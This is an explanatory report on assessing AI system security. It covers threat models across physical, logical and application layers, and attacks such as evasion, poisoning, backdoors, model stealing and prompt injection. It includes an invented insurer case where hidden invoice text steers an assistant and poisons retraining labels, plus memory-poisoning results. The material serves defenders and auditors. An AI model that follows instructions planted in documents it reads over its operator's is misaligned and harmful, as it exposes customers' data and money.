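# Assessing the Security of AI Systems: Threat Models, Audit Methods and Practitioner Confidence

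## What is attacked in an AI system, and what a security assessment is

An AI system is an information system that contains at least one AI model. Most models are built with machine learning. Developers run a training procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's weights, until its answers on a set of examples are mostly right, rather than writing the rules themselves. Ordinary software surrounds the model, feeds it inputs and acts on its outputs. AI security means protecting the whole system against people who try to misuse or damage it. A security assessment is a structured attempt to find out how well that protection works.

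Security engineers classify damage by which of three properties it compromises: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (the system does what its owner intended) and availability (the system works when its users need it). *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, links each attack it lists to these properties. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the same three but calls confidentiality "privacy". For generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content), it adds a fourth attacker aim, misuse, which means getting the system to produce material that its owner has tried to block.

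### From data collection to use

Take an imaginary lender that trains a model to predict which applicants will default, and later adds a chatbot to answer customers' questions.

The lender starts by collecting data on past loans, incomes, addresses and repayments. A fraudster might want to steal those records, while another attacker might prefer to add to them, because training data influences how the model later behaves. Adding to a lender's closed files takes an insider or a break-in, but it can be much easier to add to the training data of a language model that learns from the open web. Some publishers of large datasets distribute only a list of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on such a list and replace the pages.

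The next stage is training. The lender will probably start with a foundation model, a large general-purpose model from another firm, and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on the lender's own examples. The lender therefore relies on suppliers for the model, the code libraries and the rented computers. An attacker who controls one of these suppliers can alter the model before the lender sees it, and Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which planted behaviour survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training. The finished weights are also worth stealing, because they are the product of everything the developer spent on data and computing.

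At deployment, staff copy the weights to a server and put an interface in front of them. Anyone who can write to that server can replace the model. Some file formats also let a model file carry code that runs when the file is loaded. Python's pickle format allows this by design, as Kiribuchi and colleagues point out, and attackers exploit it by uploading malicious models to public repositories. Attackers can also target the hardware. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of memory repeatedly until electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring rows. Researchers have used this to recover part of a neural network's weights and, in another case, to wreck a network's performance by corrupting the code that runs it.

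Once the system is in use, attackers can query it just as customers can. Some want a particular wrong answer, such as an approved loan. Others want the training data or a free copy of the model. Some only want to increase the lender's computing costs, using "sponge" inputs that make the model do as much computation as possible. The chatbot's permissions are another target. If it can look up accounts or change a repayment date, an attacker who steers it can do the same without stealing a password. If the lender also uses conversations for training, every user becomes a data supplier and gains the attack opportunities of the first stage.

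### The vocabulary of an assessment

An asset is anything that has value to an organisation, according to ASPR's *Appendix B*, a US government glossary. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) counts datasets, model parameters, source code and access keys as machine learning assets, alongside servers and networks.

Foundjem and colleagues define a vulnerability as a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can exploit. This definition fits a bug better than it fits a model that answers every query as its developers intended and, by doing so, reveals the function it computes. They also describe models and datasets as vulnerable to stealing, poisoning and evasion, none of which requires a programming error, so "weakness" is often the better word.

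NIST defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation through an information system, whether by unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure, modification or denial of service. Risk combines how far such an event threatens the system with how severe the outcome would be. In the lender's case, the customer files are an asset. The chatbot's inability to tell a customer's document from an instruction is a vulnerability, and a fraudster who uploads a doctored document is a threat. The risk depends on how likely such an upload is and on what the chatbot could then access.

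NIST's glossary defines a system's *attack surface* as the points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. Including data extraction matters a great deal for AI, because it makes a public query box part of the attack surface even if nobody can break in through it. An AI system's attack surface has a physical layer (chips and sensors), a logical layer (training data and weights) and an application layer (prompts, documents and tools).

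A threat model states what an organisation wants to protect, from whom, and what that attacker knows, can do and wants. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the weights, a black-box attacker can only send queries and read the answers, and gray-box covers everything between. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical and defend white-box analysis as a test against the worst case. They list capabilities separately: control over part of the training data, the training labels, the model's parameters, the source code or the inputs at the time of use, or query access alone. For generative systems, they add control over resources, such as web pages, that the model will read while it works.

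The verdict depends on these entries. The lender's default model may hold up well against an applicant who sees only "yes" or "no" but poorly against an employee who can download the weights.

### The main attacks on models

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. The changed input is an adversarial example. In the standard demonstration, a perturbation too faint for people to notice turns a picture of a panda into what the model labels a gibbon. One quick way to compute such a perturbation, the fast gradient sign method, needs a single step:

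x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, and L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which changing each pixel makes the answer worse. The attacker moves each pixel in that direction by the same tiny amount ε, and this evasion breaks the system's integrity.

Poisoning happens earlier, in the training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early attack on spam filters in which researchers wrote training "spam" full of words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and blocked so many real messages that it was of little use, which is a loss of availability. Poisoning can also target only a few chosen inputs, which causes a loss of integrity.

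A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Researchers have planted backdoors in face recognition models using ordinary objects, such as sunglasses and earrings, as triggers. With sunglasses as the trigger, the model recognises people correctly until somebody puts them on. The attacker usually has to alter both the training data and the input at the time of use. This attack also compromises integrity, and the damage is hard to notice because the model performs normally on inputs without the trigger.

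The next three attacks break confidentiality. In membership inference, the attacker queries a model to find out whether a particular record was in its training data. Kiribuchi and colleagues give the example of a model trained only on records of people who defaulted on loans. An attacker who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training set also learns that the neighbour defaulted. The attack works because training lowers the model's loss on the examples in the training set. The simplest version computes the loss on a record and guesses that the record was in the set if the loss is below a threshold, such as the average loss on training examples. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this rule reaches about the same precision at low false-positive rates as a method that trains thousands of imitation models for comparison.

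Model inversion reconstructs a typical input for a given output. The attacker starts with an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the model's confidence in a target class. With a face recogniser whose classes are individual people, the result can be a likeness of one of them. This likeness represents the class and does not recover any one training photograph, whereas other attacks extract memorised records word for word.

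Model stealing, which both taxonomies call model extraction, means copying a model's function by querying it and training on the answers. A competitor could send the lender's scoring service many thousands of invented applicants and train its own model on the scores. An exact copy is out of reach, according to work that Vassilev and colleagues cite, so the attacker aims for a model that does about as well at the same task. The attacker can also study the copy, with white-box knowledge, to prepare evasion attacks on the original. Developers use much the same procedure with permission, under the name of knowledge distillation, to make small models out of their own large ones.

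Prompt injection is an attack on language models in which the attacker places instructions in text that the model reads, so that it follows them instead of its operator's. The model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on in a single stream, with nothing that reliably marks which sentences are instructions. An applicant might upload a bank statement with a line in white type telling the chatbot to include another customer's balance in its reply, which would break confidentiality. A line that made the chatbot misstate the interest rate would break integrity, and one that set it an endless task before every answer would break availability. The injection is direct when the attacker is the user, and indirect when a third party plants the text in a document or web page, in which case the victim is often the user.

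Neither list of attacks is final, and the two count attacks differently. Kiribuchi and colleagues object that NIST's scheme, which sorts attacks by type of system and the attacker's aim, describes some attacks several times and gives model poisoning three separate identifiers. They sort attacks by technique instead, into eleven types. A count of "attack types covered" in an assessment therefore means little unless the reader knows which list the assessor used.

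### Attackers, accidents and a misread road sign

Kiribuchi and colleagues treat AI security as one part of AI safety, by which they mean safe, reliable and ethical operation in general. For an assessment, it is more useful to separate the two and call a failure a security failure if an attacker caused it and a safety failure otherwise. NIST's taxonomy makes the same distinction and excludes ordinary inaccuracy.

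The distinction between an attack and an accidental failure is easy to state but can be hard to apply. Suppose a car reads a stop sign as a speed limit and drives on. Snow may have covered half the sign, the paint may have faded, or somebody may have put black and white stickers on it in a computed pattern. Vassilev and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used such stickers, which kept fooling a sign classifier in varied physical conditions. The car's log could show the same wrong label in all three cases, so investigators need evidence from outside the model, such as a photograph of the sign or a second sign with the same stickers. Some cases fall in between. If a teenager puts a band sticker on the sign and it happens to confuse the camera, a person has caused the failure without attacking the system.

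The distinction matters because the likelihood of each kind of failure has to be estimated differently. If a carmaker tests its system on ten thousand ordinary signs and finds ten errors, it can estimate fairly well how often wear and weather will cause errors. But it has learned very little about the risk from an attacker, who needs only one pattern that works and can search for it privately.

Attacks *on* AI also differ from attacks made *with* AI. A criminal who has a chatbot write phishing emails is attacking the people who receive them, and the chatbot maker's security may be intact. An attack can be both, as when someone uses a deepfake (a synthetic image or video of a person) to fool a face recognition system. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification, with methods that included deepfakes, masks and pictures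 of other people. NIST's taxonomy classifies these attempts as evasion.

Many attacks on AI systems neither use machine learning nor exploit a weakness in it, such as the theft of a model's weights with a stolen password. Both taxonomies leave these attacks to conventional cybersecurity, which is reasonable for a taxonomy. An assessor has to cover them too, because the lender loses its model whether the thief uses a machine learning attack or a password.

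### What an assessment has to deliver

A usable assessment contains four things: a scope, a threat model, evidence, and a judgement of the risk that remains.

The scope of an assessment specifies which system, which version and which parts the assessor examined. *AI Threats*, a book chapter for practitioners from No Starch Press, uses two diagrams to show how much the scope matters. The first shows a service that outsiders reach only through its interface. The second shows the whole pipeline, including the notebooks where engineers train models, the third-party libraries, the stored model file and the administrator's access route. Most of the pipeline's weak points do not appear in the first diagram. An inventory of components, which the industry calls an AI bill of materials, helps assessors avoid overlooking components.

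The threat model comes next and should be specific to the organisation. A start-up that builds on another company's model through an interface faces different attackers from a multinational that sells AI products to clients with strict security demands. No Starch Press expects the resulting report to describe the architecture, rank threats by severity and probability, set out realistic attack scenarios and recommend countermeasures.

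Ranking threats is theoretical analysis, while evidence records what the assessor did to the actual system and what happened. It includes the configurations and code that reviewers read, the attacks that testers tried, and the access and time they had. The record should include this effort because a failed attack shows only that this attack, with this much effort, did not work. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may underestimate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck could do, and that results can change when new attacks appear or the model gains new capabilities.

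Remaining risk is the risk left once the organisation's defences are in place. An assessor cannot claim that it is zero, because most defences for learned models rest on the observation that they seem to work, and the widely used algorithms have no security proofs comparable to those in parts of cryptography. The assessor therefore has to say which attacks could still succeed, how likely and how costly they would be, and on what assumptions. The organisation then decides whether that risk is acceptable. NIST's taxonomy does not recommend any level of tolerable risk, on the ground that it depends too much on the application.

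### Four meanings of "confidence"

Surveys often ask practitioners how confident they are in the security of their AI, but "confident" can refer to at least four different beliefs.

- Perceived current risk: how likely the respondent thinks it is that somebody will attack the system and do harm.
- Readiness for attack: whether the respondent's organisation could detect an attack, contain it and recover.
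- Trust in one's tools: whether the scanners, filters and monitoring products do what their makers claim.
- Trust in one's own assessment: whether, after a review that found nothing serious, the respondent believes that nothing serious was there to find.

One person can hold very different views on the four. The lender's security chief may rate the current risk as low because nobody has ever reported an attack, though the same would be expected if nobody were looking for attacks. She may be right to trust her vulnerability scanner completely for the web server and still have no idea whether the default model contains a backdoor, since the scanner never examines the weights. She may also have good reason to feel ready because her response team is well rehearsed, without knowing whether last month's review was any good.

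A survey that finds 70 per cent of firms "confident" in the second sense therefore does not contradict one that finds 30 per cent confident in the fourth, and averaging the two figures would be meaningless. Confidence in the fourth sense is also the hardest to check. A firm can test its readiness with a drill and its tools with known attacks, but it can test its trust in an assessment only by having someone else look for what the assessor missed.

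## Threat models across the physical, logical and application layers

A threat model records which attackers the assessor considered, which anyone checking the assessment for gaps needs to know. A threat model for an AI system usually has to cover more than one attacker, because different people have access to different parts of the system. A customer who can tamper with what a camera photographs, for example, usually cannot reach the training data, but an engineer might. Dividing the system into physical, logical and application layers makes it easier to identify who could reach each part and how.

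A motor insurer, for example, might use an automated claims system. A policyholder photographs the damaged car in the insurer's phone app, and an image classifier grades the damage as minor, moderate or severe. A language-model assistant then reads the claim form, the repair invoice and any letters, looks up the policy, and can start a payment of up to £2,000 by itself. A human adjuster handles larger claims. Ordinary software blocks any invoice above a fixed ceiling for the classifier's grade. The insurer made the classifier by fine-tuning an image model from a public repository, and retrains it every quarter on closed claims. It rents its servers from a cloud company. Adjusters who visit garages carry tablets with a copy of the classifier so they can work without a signal.

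The physical layer is the system's hardware, sensors, devices and surroundings. The logical layer is the training data, the training process, the weights and the behaviour the model has learned. The application layer is everything around the model that turns its output into an action, including prompts, retrieved documents, tools, permissions and business rules.

### The physical layer

The insurer's physical assets are the phone cameras, the tablets and the rented chips. The damaged car also belongs in the physical layer, because the camera records it and the policyholder controls it completely. He can change what the classifier receives without touching a computer.

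Changing an object is harder than changing an image file. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames with which researchers made face recognition systems miss the wearer or take him for somebody else. A printed pattern like this has to keep working when the distance, angle and light change. A technique called expectation over transformation searches for a change δ that raises the model's loss on average over many simulated views:

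maximise over δ: E_{t∼T} [ L(t(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is the picture of the object, y is its correct label, L is the loss, and t is a simulated view, such as a rotation or a change in lighting, drawn from a set T. Object detectors, which draw boxes around things before labelling them, are harder to fool than plain classifiers because the pattern has to work in many boxes of different sizes. Insurance software that locates a dent before grading it is therefore probably harder to attack.

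The chips have different attackers. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a review of attacks on systems that combine several AI models, sort attackers by four levels of access:

- Remote software access: the attacker can only send requests, like a policyholder using the app.
- Privileged software access: the attacker controls the operating system or the software that divides a server among customers, like a corrupt administrator at the cloud company.
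- Digital hardware access: the attacker can read hardware measurements, for instance by renting space on the same machine as the insurer.
- Physical hardware access: the attacker holds the device, like someone who steals a tablet.

A cloud customer who shares a machine with the model may be able to use a side channel, which is information that leaks through how a computation runs instead of through its output. Execution times and hardware performance counters depend on the model's structure, so an attacker who measures them can infer the layer architecture and sometimes the weights. Extracting the model from a stolen tablet is easier because the thief can read the memory through a debug port or with a cold-boot attack, which recovers data that remains in memory chips after a restart.

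Kiribuchi and colleagues list access to physical memory as a precondition for every Rowhammer attack they cover, and one version also requires internal information about the model. An assessor could reasonably rank Rowhammer low for the insurer's servers. The stolen tablet should rank much higher, because it gives the thief full knowledge of a classifier that also runs on the servers.

### The logical layer

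The assets in the logical layer are the photos and their labels, the downloaded base model, the finished weights, and the function the classifier computes. Attackers can enter through every source of training data, the repository, the retraining job and the query interface. They include fraudulent policyholders, bribed adjusters, dishonest suppliers and competitors who want a free copy of the model.

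Vassilev and colleagues treat control over labels separately from control over training data. The distinction matters for the insurer because a policyholder supplies the photos, but the insurer's staff and software decide what grade goes on file. The policyholder is therefore limited to "clean-label" poisoning, in which the attacker contributes examples but does not choose their labels. A bribed adjuster can also set the label, which makes poisoning much easier.

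A backdoor attack usually requires the attacker to influence the training data and to put the trigger in an input. An ordinary policyholder can always put the trigger in his next photo. If the insurer retrains on closed claims, his earlier photos may also let him influence the training data.

The base model came from a stranger, who may have planted a backdoor in it. The assistant also has a supply-chain risk. Some providers let customers fine-tune a language model through an interface, and Kiribuchi and colleagues cite work in which attackers used such access to recover training data. They also cite work in which attackers with access to a model's internals removed its safeguards by fine-tuning it. A contractor with access to the insurer's fine-tuning account would be a plausible attacker, but an assessor who considers only outsiders would miss him.

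### The application layer

Most of the money can be reached through the application layer. The assets in this layer are the customer files, the authority to start payments, and the assistant's credentials, standing instructions and computing budget. Any text the assistant reads is an entry point, so the typical attacker is someone who can send the insurer a document. That includes garages, solicitors and anyone who knows the claims department's email address.

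Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, explains the weakness by ranking whose instructions should count. The model's developer comes first, then the operator (here the insurer), then the user, and last the environment, which includes web pages, invoices and tool results. Most agents, meaning language models that plan and act through tools, treat text from the environment as trustworthy. Chu calls this "principal trust inversion" and traces every attack on tool use in the survey to it. The assistant should treat an invoice only as evidence about a repair, but it may follow instructions in the invoice as though the claims manager had written them.

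The damage depends on what the assistant is allowed to do and how other software handles its output. If the assistant logs in to the payment system with its own credentials, that system cannot distinguish a payment an adjuster wanted from one caused by instructions in an invoice. If an adjuster opens the assistant's summary in a web page that displays it without filtering, text copied from an attacker's letter can run as code in the browser.

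Memory allows an attack in one session to take effect in a later one. Many agents keep notes between sessions, so an invoice in March could lead the assistant to note that a certain garage needs no checks, and that note could affect another customer's claim in June. Chu points out that neither session alone contains evidence of the whole attack, because one shows an ordinary write to memory and the other an ordinary read. In MINJA, an experiment that Chu cites, attackers who could only send queries succeeded in planting memory entries 98.2 per cent of the time.

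### How goal, knowledge and capability change the attacks

A policyholder who uses the app can only send photos and read results. If he wants money, he looks for a photo that the classifier grades too high. A competitor posing as a policyholder would try to steal the model, a private investigator would use membership inference to learn whether a certain car was in an earlier claim, and a vandal would try to run up the computing bill. The insurer has to consider all four, even though they have the same access.

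An attacker's knowledge of the system mostly changes how much effort the attack takes. Suppose he wants a scratch graded as severe. With the weights, he can compute the gradient to see which changes help. If the app shows a confidence score, he can estimate the gradient by making small changes and watching the score. If it shows only the grade, he has to probe for the boundary between "minor" and "severe", which takes longer. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. He could make that many in an afternoon with an unlimited "instant estimate" button, but not through a process that accepts one claim per policy.

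Keeping the weights secret gives less protection than one might expect, because adversarial examples prepared on a substitute model often transfer to the real target. The insurer's base model is public, so an attacker can build the substitute from it. According to work that Vassilev and colleagues cite, transfer depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the substitute is. They define a white-box attacker as also knowing the defences, so an assessor who gives the attacker the weights but no knowledge of the upload filter has tested a weaker attacker than that definition requires.

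Changing an attacker's capabilities rules out some attacks or makes new ones possible. Kiribuchi and colleagues list the capability that researchers assumed in each published attack, and an assessor can use the list to see which attacks a control rules out. Returning only the grade and capping uploads makes model stealing and query-based evasion harder, but does not prevent injected instructions, which require only one uploaded document. Keeping the classifier off tablets closes one route to white-box knowledge, but the public base model remains another. How often real attackers have the access that researchers assume is a separate empirical question.

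The table applies this to the insurer. The last column lists tests the insurer would run on its own test copy of the system.

| Layer | Asset | Attack | Precondition | Consequence | Test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Damage photos | Printed pattern on the car (evasion) | Control of the car; knowledge of the classifier or a similar one | A scratch graded as severe | Photograph printed test patterns in varied light and at varied angles through the real app |
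| Physical | Classifier on tablets | Reading weights from memory | Possession of a tablet | White-box knowledge for later attacks | Ask a hardware specialist to recover the model from a test tablet |
| Physical | Classifier on rented servers | Side channel | A program on the same machine | Leak of the model's architecture | Measure from a second account whether timings and counters vary with the model |
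| Physical | Weights in memory | Rowhammer | Access to neighbouring memory | Wrong grades | Induce faults on the same type of memory; compare loaded weights with the original |
| Logical | Closed-claim photos | Backdoor poisoning | Photos in the training set, and influence over labels or a clean-label method | Wrong grade whenever the trigger appears | Search for triggers; retrain without suspect sources and compare |
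| Logical | Base model | Planted backdoor or code in the model file | Control of the supplier or repository | Hidden behaviour, or a compromised server | Check origin, scan the file for code, test the weights for triggers |
| Logical | Classifier's function | Model stealing | Many queries | A competitor's copy; easier evasion | Try to train a copy within the live query limits |
| Logical | Claim records | Membership inference | Queries, ideally with scores | An outsider learns that someone made a claim | Compare scores on training records and on unseen records |
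| Application | Payment authority | Indirect prompt injection | Ability to send a document | Payment to the wrong account | Submit documents with harmless planted instructions and log every tool call |
| Application | Assistant's memory | Poisoned note | Memory that persists between sessions | Mishandling of later claims | Plant a marker in one session and look for its effect in later ones |
| Application | Adjuster's browser | Unfiltered output | The page runs what the assistant writes | Attacker's code runs inside the firm | Make the assistant produce harmless markup and check whether it runs |

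### An attack that crosses the layers

The rows of the table are separate, but an attacker may need several of them in turn. For example, a garage owner may want the classifier to overrate damage whenever he chooses. He has no access to the training data, but he can submit genuine claims for scratches, with honest invoices for a few hundred pounds.

The garage owner leaves the same small round sticker near the scratch on each car. Each invoice also contains hidden text that makes the assistant record the final grade as "severe" when it summarises the closed claim. These claims are still paid correctly, because the payment rule uses the classifier's own grade, which the hidden text cannot change, and the invoices are well below every ceiling. At the end of the quarter, the retraining job collects the photos from closed claims and uses the final grade in each summary as the label. If enough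 of these claims are in the training set, the classifier learns to associate the sticker with severe damage. The garage owner can then submit a stickered scratch with an inflated invoice, and the payment rule approves it.

A reviewer of the physical layer would find real photos of real cars. A reviewer of the logical layer would find that every training example came from the insurer's own files and that nobody had broken in. Accuracy on held-out photos would also look normal, because any held-out photo that shows the sticker has the same false label, so the model's matching prediction counts as correct. A search for triggers might reveal the sticker, but a reviewer who trusts in-house data has little reason to run one. A reviewer of the application layer might well discover that an invoice can change the grade in the summary, but would probably rate the flaw as minor because no payment depends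 on that grade. Someone has to trace the grade from the summary into the retraining job to see that a person who can upload a document can also choose training labels.

This chain is invented, and the number of claims it would take depends on the size of the training set. Banerjee and colleagues describe a different chain, in which an attacker's prompt triggers a bug in a software library, the bug causes repeated access to the memory next to the weights, and the resulting bit flips make a model misclassify objects. They offer it as an illustration, but the argument behind it is sound. Each step supplies the access that the next step needs, so an attack that seems to require physical access to the hardware may start with a remote message. Before ruling out Rowhammer, an assessor would have to check whether a prompt can reach any software that can access the memory.

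### Where the published schemes draw their boundaries

Assessors usually start from an existing framework, such as STRIDE, a checklist from conventional software security. It lists six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The analyst draws how data moves through the system and considers each kind of threat at each point. Several researchers have adapted STRIDE to AI, and two separate methods are called STRIDE-AI. Mauri and Damiani introduced the earlier one in 2021. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz introduced the later one in *STRIDE-AI* (2026), which does not cite the earlier method.

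Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz give each of the six STRIDE threats an AI counterpart. Spoofing becomes impersonating a trusted model, tampering becomes poisoning, and repudiation becomes losing the records that link an output to its source. Information disclosure becomes model inversion, denial of service becomes exhausting computing resources, and elevation of privilege becomes bypassing a model's safety training. They apply these threats across five layers: user interface, application, model, infrastructure and data sources.

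Their counterparts work fairly well for the insurer's assistant but badly for its classifier, because none of the six covers evasion. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz do recommend a tool for testing evasion later in the process, but an analyst who followed only the mapping could overlook an evasion attack such as a patterned film on a car door.

Other schemes divide the system differently, so they place the insurer's downloaded base model in different layers. Foundjem and colleagues use data, software, storage, system and network levels, and place models at the data level with datasets and passwords. Banerjee and colleagues put models in the application layer, above software and hardware. Chu's Layered Attack Surface Model has seven layers: foundation, cognitive, memory, tool execution, coordination between agents, ecosystem and governance. It places a tampered base model in the ecosystem layer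 while the model is a download and in the foundation layer once it is running. A report stating that "the application layer passed" therefore may or may not mean that somebody tested the classifier for backdoors.

Chu justifies the seven layers with a formal claim that a defence confined to one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. If the defence reads only material from its own layer, and the attack leaves no trace there, the defence does not improve the chance of detection. The claim is correct but follows almost directly from its assumptions. Its usefulness to an assessor depends on how often real attacks stay inside one layer, and Chu's own examples are chains that cross several.

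Chu's more useful addition is to sort attacks by the time gap between planting the attack and the harm it causes: none, within a session, across sessions, or not tied to sessions, as with a backdoor in the weights. Chu sorted 116 papers on agent security by layer and by this gap, and found no benchmark that tests for harm in a later session or for dormant behaviour. Chu did the sorting alone and does not claim that any count is accurate to better than plus or minus one.

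Three widely used references do not divide threats into physical, logical and application layers. The NIST taxonomy groups attacks by the attacker's aims and lists the capabilities each attack requires. Vassilev and colleagues published the current edition in March 2025. NIST has since recorded an error on the page where the index of attacks begins, so assessors who copy identifiers from the index should check them. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications comes from a non-profit project known for its list of web vulnerabilities. The 2025 version lists the weaknesses in language-model applications that OWASP considers most critical, including prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and supply-chain problems.

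MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue run by the US research organisation MITRE, sorts attacks into tactics, which are an attacker's intermediate aims, and techniques, which are the means. Version 5.0.0 had 66 techniques in September 2025, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). By November, version 5.1.0 had 84, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI. The guide also mentions a further update in February 2026. Because the catalogue changes quickly, an assessment that claims "full ATLAS coverage" should state the version it used. Since version 5.0.0, the catalogue has also graded how much evidence there is for each technique. The first grade, "feasible", is for techniques that have worked only in research. These grades can help an assessor who doesn't have time to test every technique decide which ones to test.

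MITRE (2026) also mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight, to ATLAS techniques to find the steps attackers most depend on. In May, MITRE (2026) described code that replays prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, which would let defenders try an ATLAS technique on their own system.

### What the schemes leave out

The stickered car fits poorly into almost all of these schemes. The NIST taxonomy covers physical evasion in detail but leaves out conventional attacks on the computing platform. Banerjee and colleagues cover chips and memory thoroughly but say little about objects in front of a camera. Chu excludes both hardware and attacks on image classifiers, which leaves out the tablets and the damage classifier. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz say that their method does not yet cover attacks that combine text with images.

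The catalogues also have gaps. Kiribuchi and colleagues compared ATLAS version 4.8.0 with their own eleven attack types and found no entry for Rowhammer, malicious fine-tuning or inferring the general make-up of a training set. Later versions may have filled some of these gaps. The OWASP list covers only language-model applications and gives little information about what an attacker must be able to do, so the insurer cannot use it to tell whether a garage owner or only an insider could exploit a weakness.

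Grouping attacks under one category can also hide differences that matter for defence. Chu compares two real incidents in the same OWASP category. In one, a malicious connector copied users' outgoing emails to an outsider. In the other, text in a project's files led the coding assistant GitHub Copilot to run an attacker's code. Checking where a connector came from would help against the first attack, but preventing the second required limits on what Copilot could do after reading a file.

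Scoring can give a damaging attack a low priority. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz multiply likelihood by impact, each from 1 to 5, and call a result of 5 or less "low". They give a likelihood of 1 to attacks that need significant resources and have no public tools, and their example is tampering with a model's weights. Such an attack can't score above 5, so it is always rated "low", however much damage it does. If the insurer used this scheme, a backdoor in its classifier would be at the bottom of the list before anyone had looked for one.

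### Trials with people who make threat models

Even a complete scheme can fail when people use it, and *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) reports a small trial of this. In its method, the user first names a key asset and a security goal, then draws the architecture with ready-made symbols. The software lists the assets and known threats to them. The user then picks the relevant threats, chooses controls and, if needed, estimates the money at risk. The threats come from ATLAS, from another OWASP guide and from the EU's cybersecurity agency.

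As a baseline, four experts identified 44 threats to a planned healthcare data platform. Seven people with no security background, including a pharmacist and a lawyer, then modelled the same platform with the software. The experts judged that four of the seven, including the pharmacist, found all the relevant threats. This result is encouraging but limited, because the software listed 96 threats, including all 44 from the baseline, so participants only had to recognise threats, not think of them. Nobody did the task without the software for comparison. Ratings of the software's ease of use ranged from 45 to 85 out of 100, with an average of about 62.

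Their second study, at a law firm, shows a risk of starting with assets. The firm wanted a language model to draft objection letters from customer data and from case files supplied by an outside service. It chose confidentiality as its goal and customer data as its key asset, and set the case files aside because they were not critical to the company. But an instruction planted in one of those files could expose the customer data. The insurer would make the same mistake if it left invoices out of its threat model because they are worth nothing to a thief.

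Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried their method on one chatbot in a test environment. They ran 50 hostile prompts three times each, and the attack success rate fell from 80 to 15 per cent after two fixes. The figures look rounded, since with 30 runs in each category a rate of 85 per cent would mean 25.5 successes. More importantly, the fall shows the effect of the two fixes, not whether an assessor with the method finds more threats than one without it.

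They acknowledge that their scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement, and they plan a study with several assessors. A difference in judgement can move a threat across the thresholds between ratings. An analyst who gives injected invoices a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5 gets a score of 20, which is "critical", while a colleague who gives the same impact but a likelihood of 2 gets 10, which is "medium".

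## Why conventional security audits miss weaknesses of learned models

Most organisations already employ or hire people to assess their software, so they tend to have the same people assess their AI systems. Their methods have a good record. In January 2002, after a worm had exploited a one-line error in its web server, Microsoft stopped writing new software for two months to fix known security bugs. This pause led to the Security Development Lifecycle, a routine that spread through the industry. *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) cites a 45 per cent fall in reported vulnerabilities between Windows XP and Windows Vista, after Microsoft had introduced the routine.

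Kumar and his seven co-authors, all at Microsoft, wanted to know how much of the routine carries over to machine learning. After interviews with 28 organisations, they listed twelve things that ordinary software security has and machine learning lacked:

- During development: a searchable catalogue of attacks, secure coding rules, static and dynamic analysis, logging, and monitoring that feeds the security team's existing alert system.
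- Before release: automated security tests in the build process, red teaming, and "transparency centres" where outsiders can inspect a product.
- During an attack: a way to track and score vulnerabilities, response playbooks, forensics, and patching.

Some of these gaps have closed. MITRE ATLAS is the catalogue of attacks they asked for. They could name only one company, Facebook, that had started an AI red team, but Tencent now offers free software that automates part of a red team's work. The value of a transparency centre is less clear. Visitors to Kaspersky's or Huawei's centres can read source code, but someone who read the weights of the insurer's damage classifier would see millions of numbers and no sign of a backdoor. How far the other gaps have closed depends on what each audit method assumes about the system.

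### Inventory and configuration review

An inventory lists what the organisation runs, and a configuration review compares each item's settings with settings known to be safe. Both methods rest on the assumption that a component's name, version and settings determine how it can fail. This holds for much of the insurer's claims system, where a reviewer might find a model server that accepts requests from anyone on the internet, a file that exposes the key to the language-model provider, or a payment account with more rights than the assistant needs. In *Securing the AI Agent*, a report from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain that an attacker who reaches an exposed model server can use up expensive computing time, copy or poison the models and, in some workflow tools, run code on the machine.

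Auditors can check a system's settings against known safe values, but nobody knows the safe value for any of a model's weights. An asset inventory can correctly list a classifier's base model, version and owner even if the base model contains a backdoor.

### Static and dynamic code analysis

A static analysis tool examines source code without running it. It maps the paths that execution can take and searches them for patterns that break a rule, such as a user's text reaching a database command unfiltered. Dynamic analysis involves running the program and observing what it does. Both methods assume that developers wrote the system's behaviour in code, so that each fault lies in a particular line, and that someone can say what the program should have done.

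Code analysis still finds many flaws in the software around a model. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines recorded flaws in which a language model's output plays a part, and places 65.9 per cent of them in four familiar categories of injection and code execution. An analysis tool could find many of these if its users configured it to treat the model's output as untrusted input.

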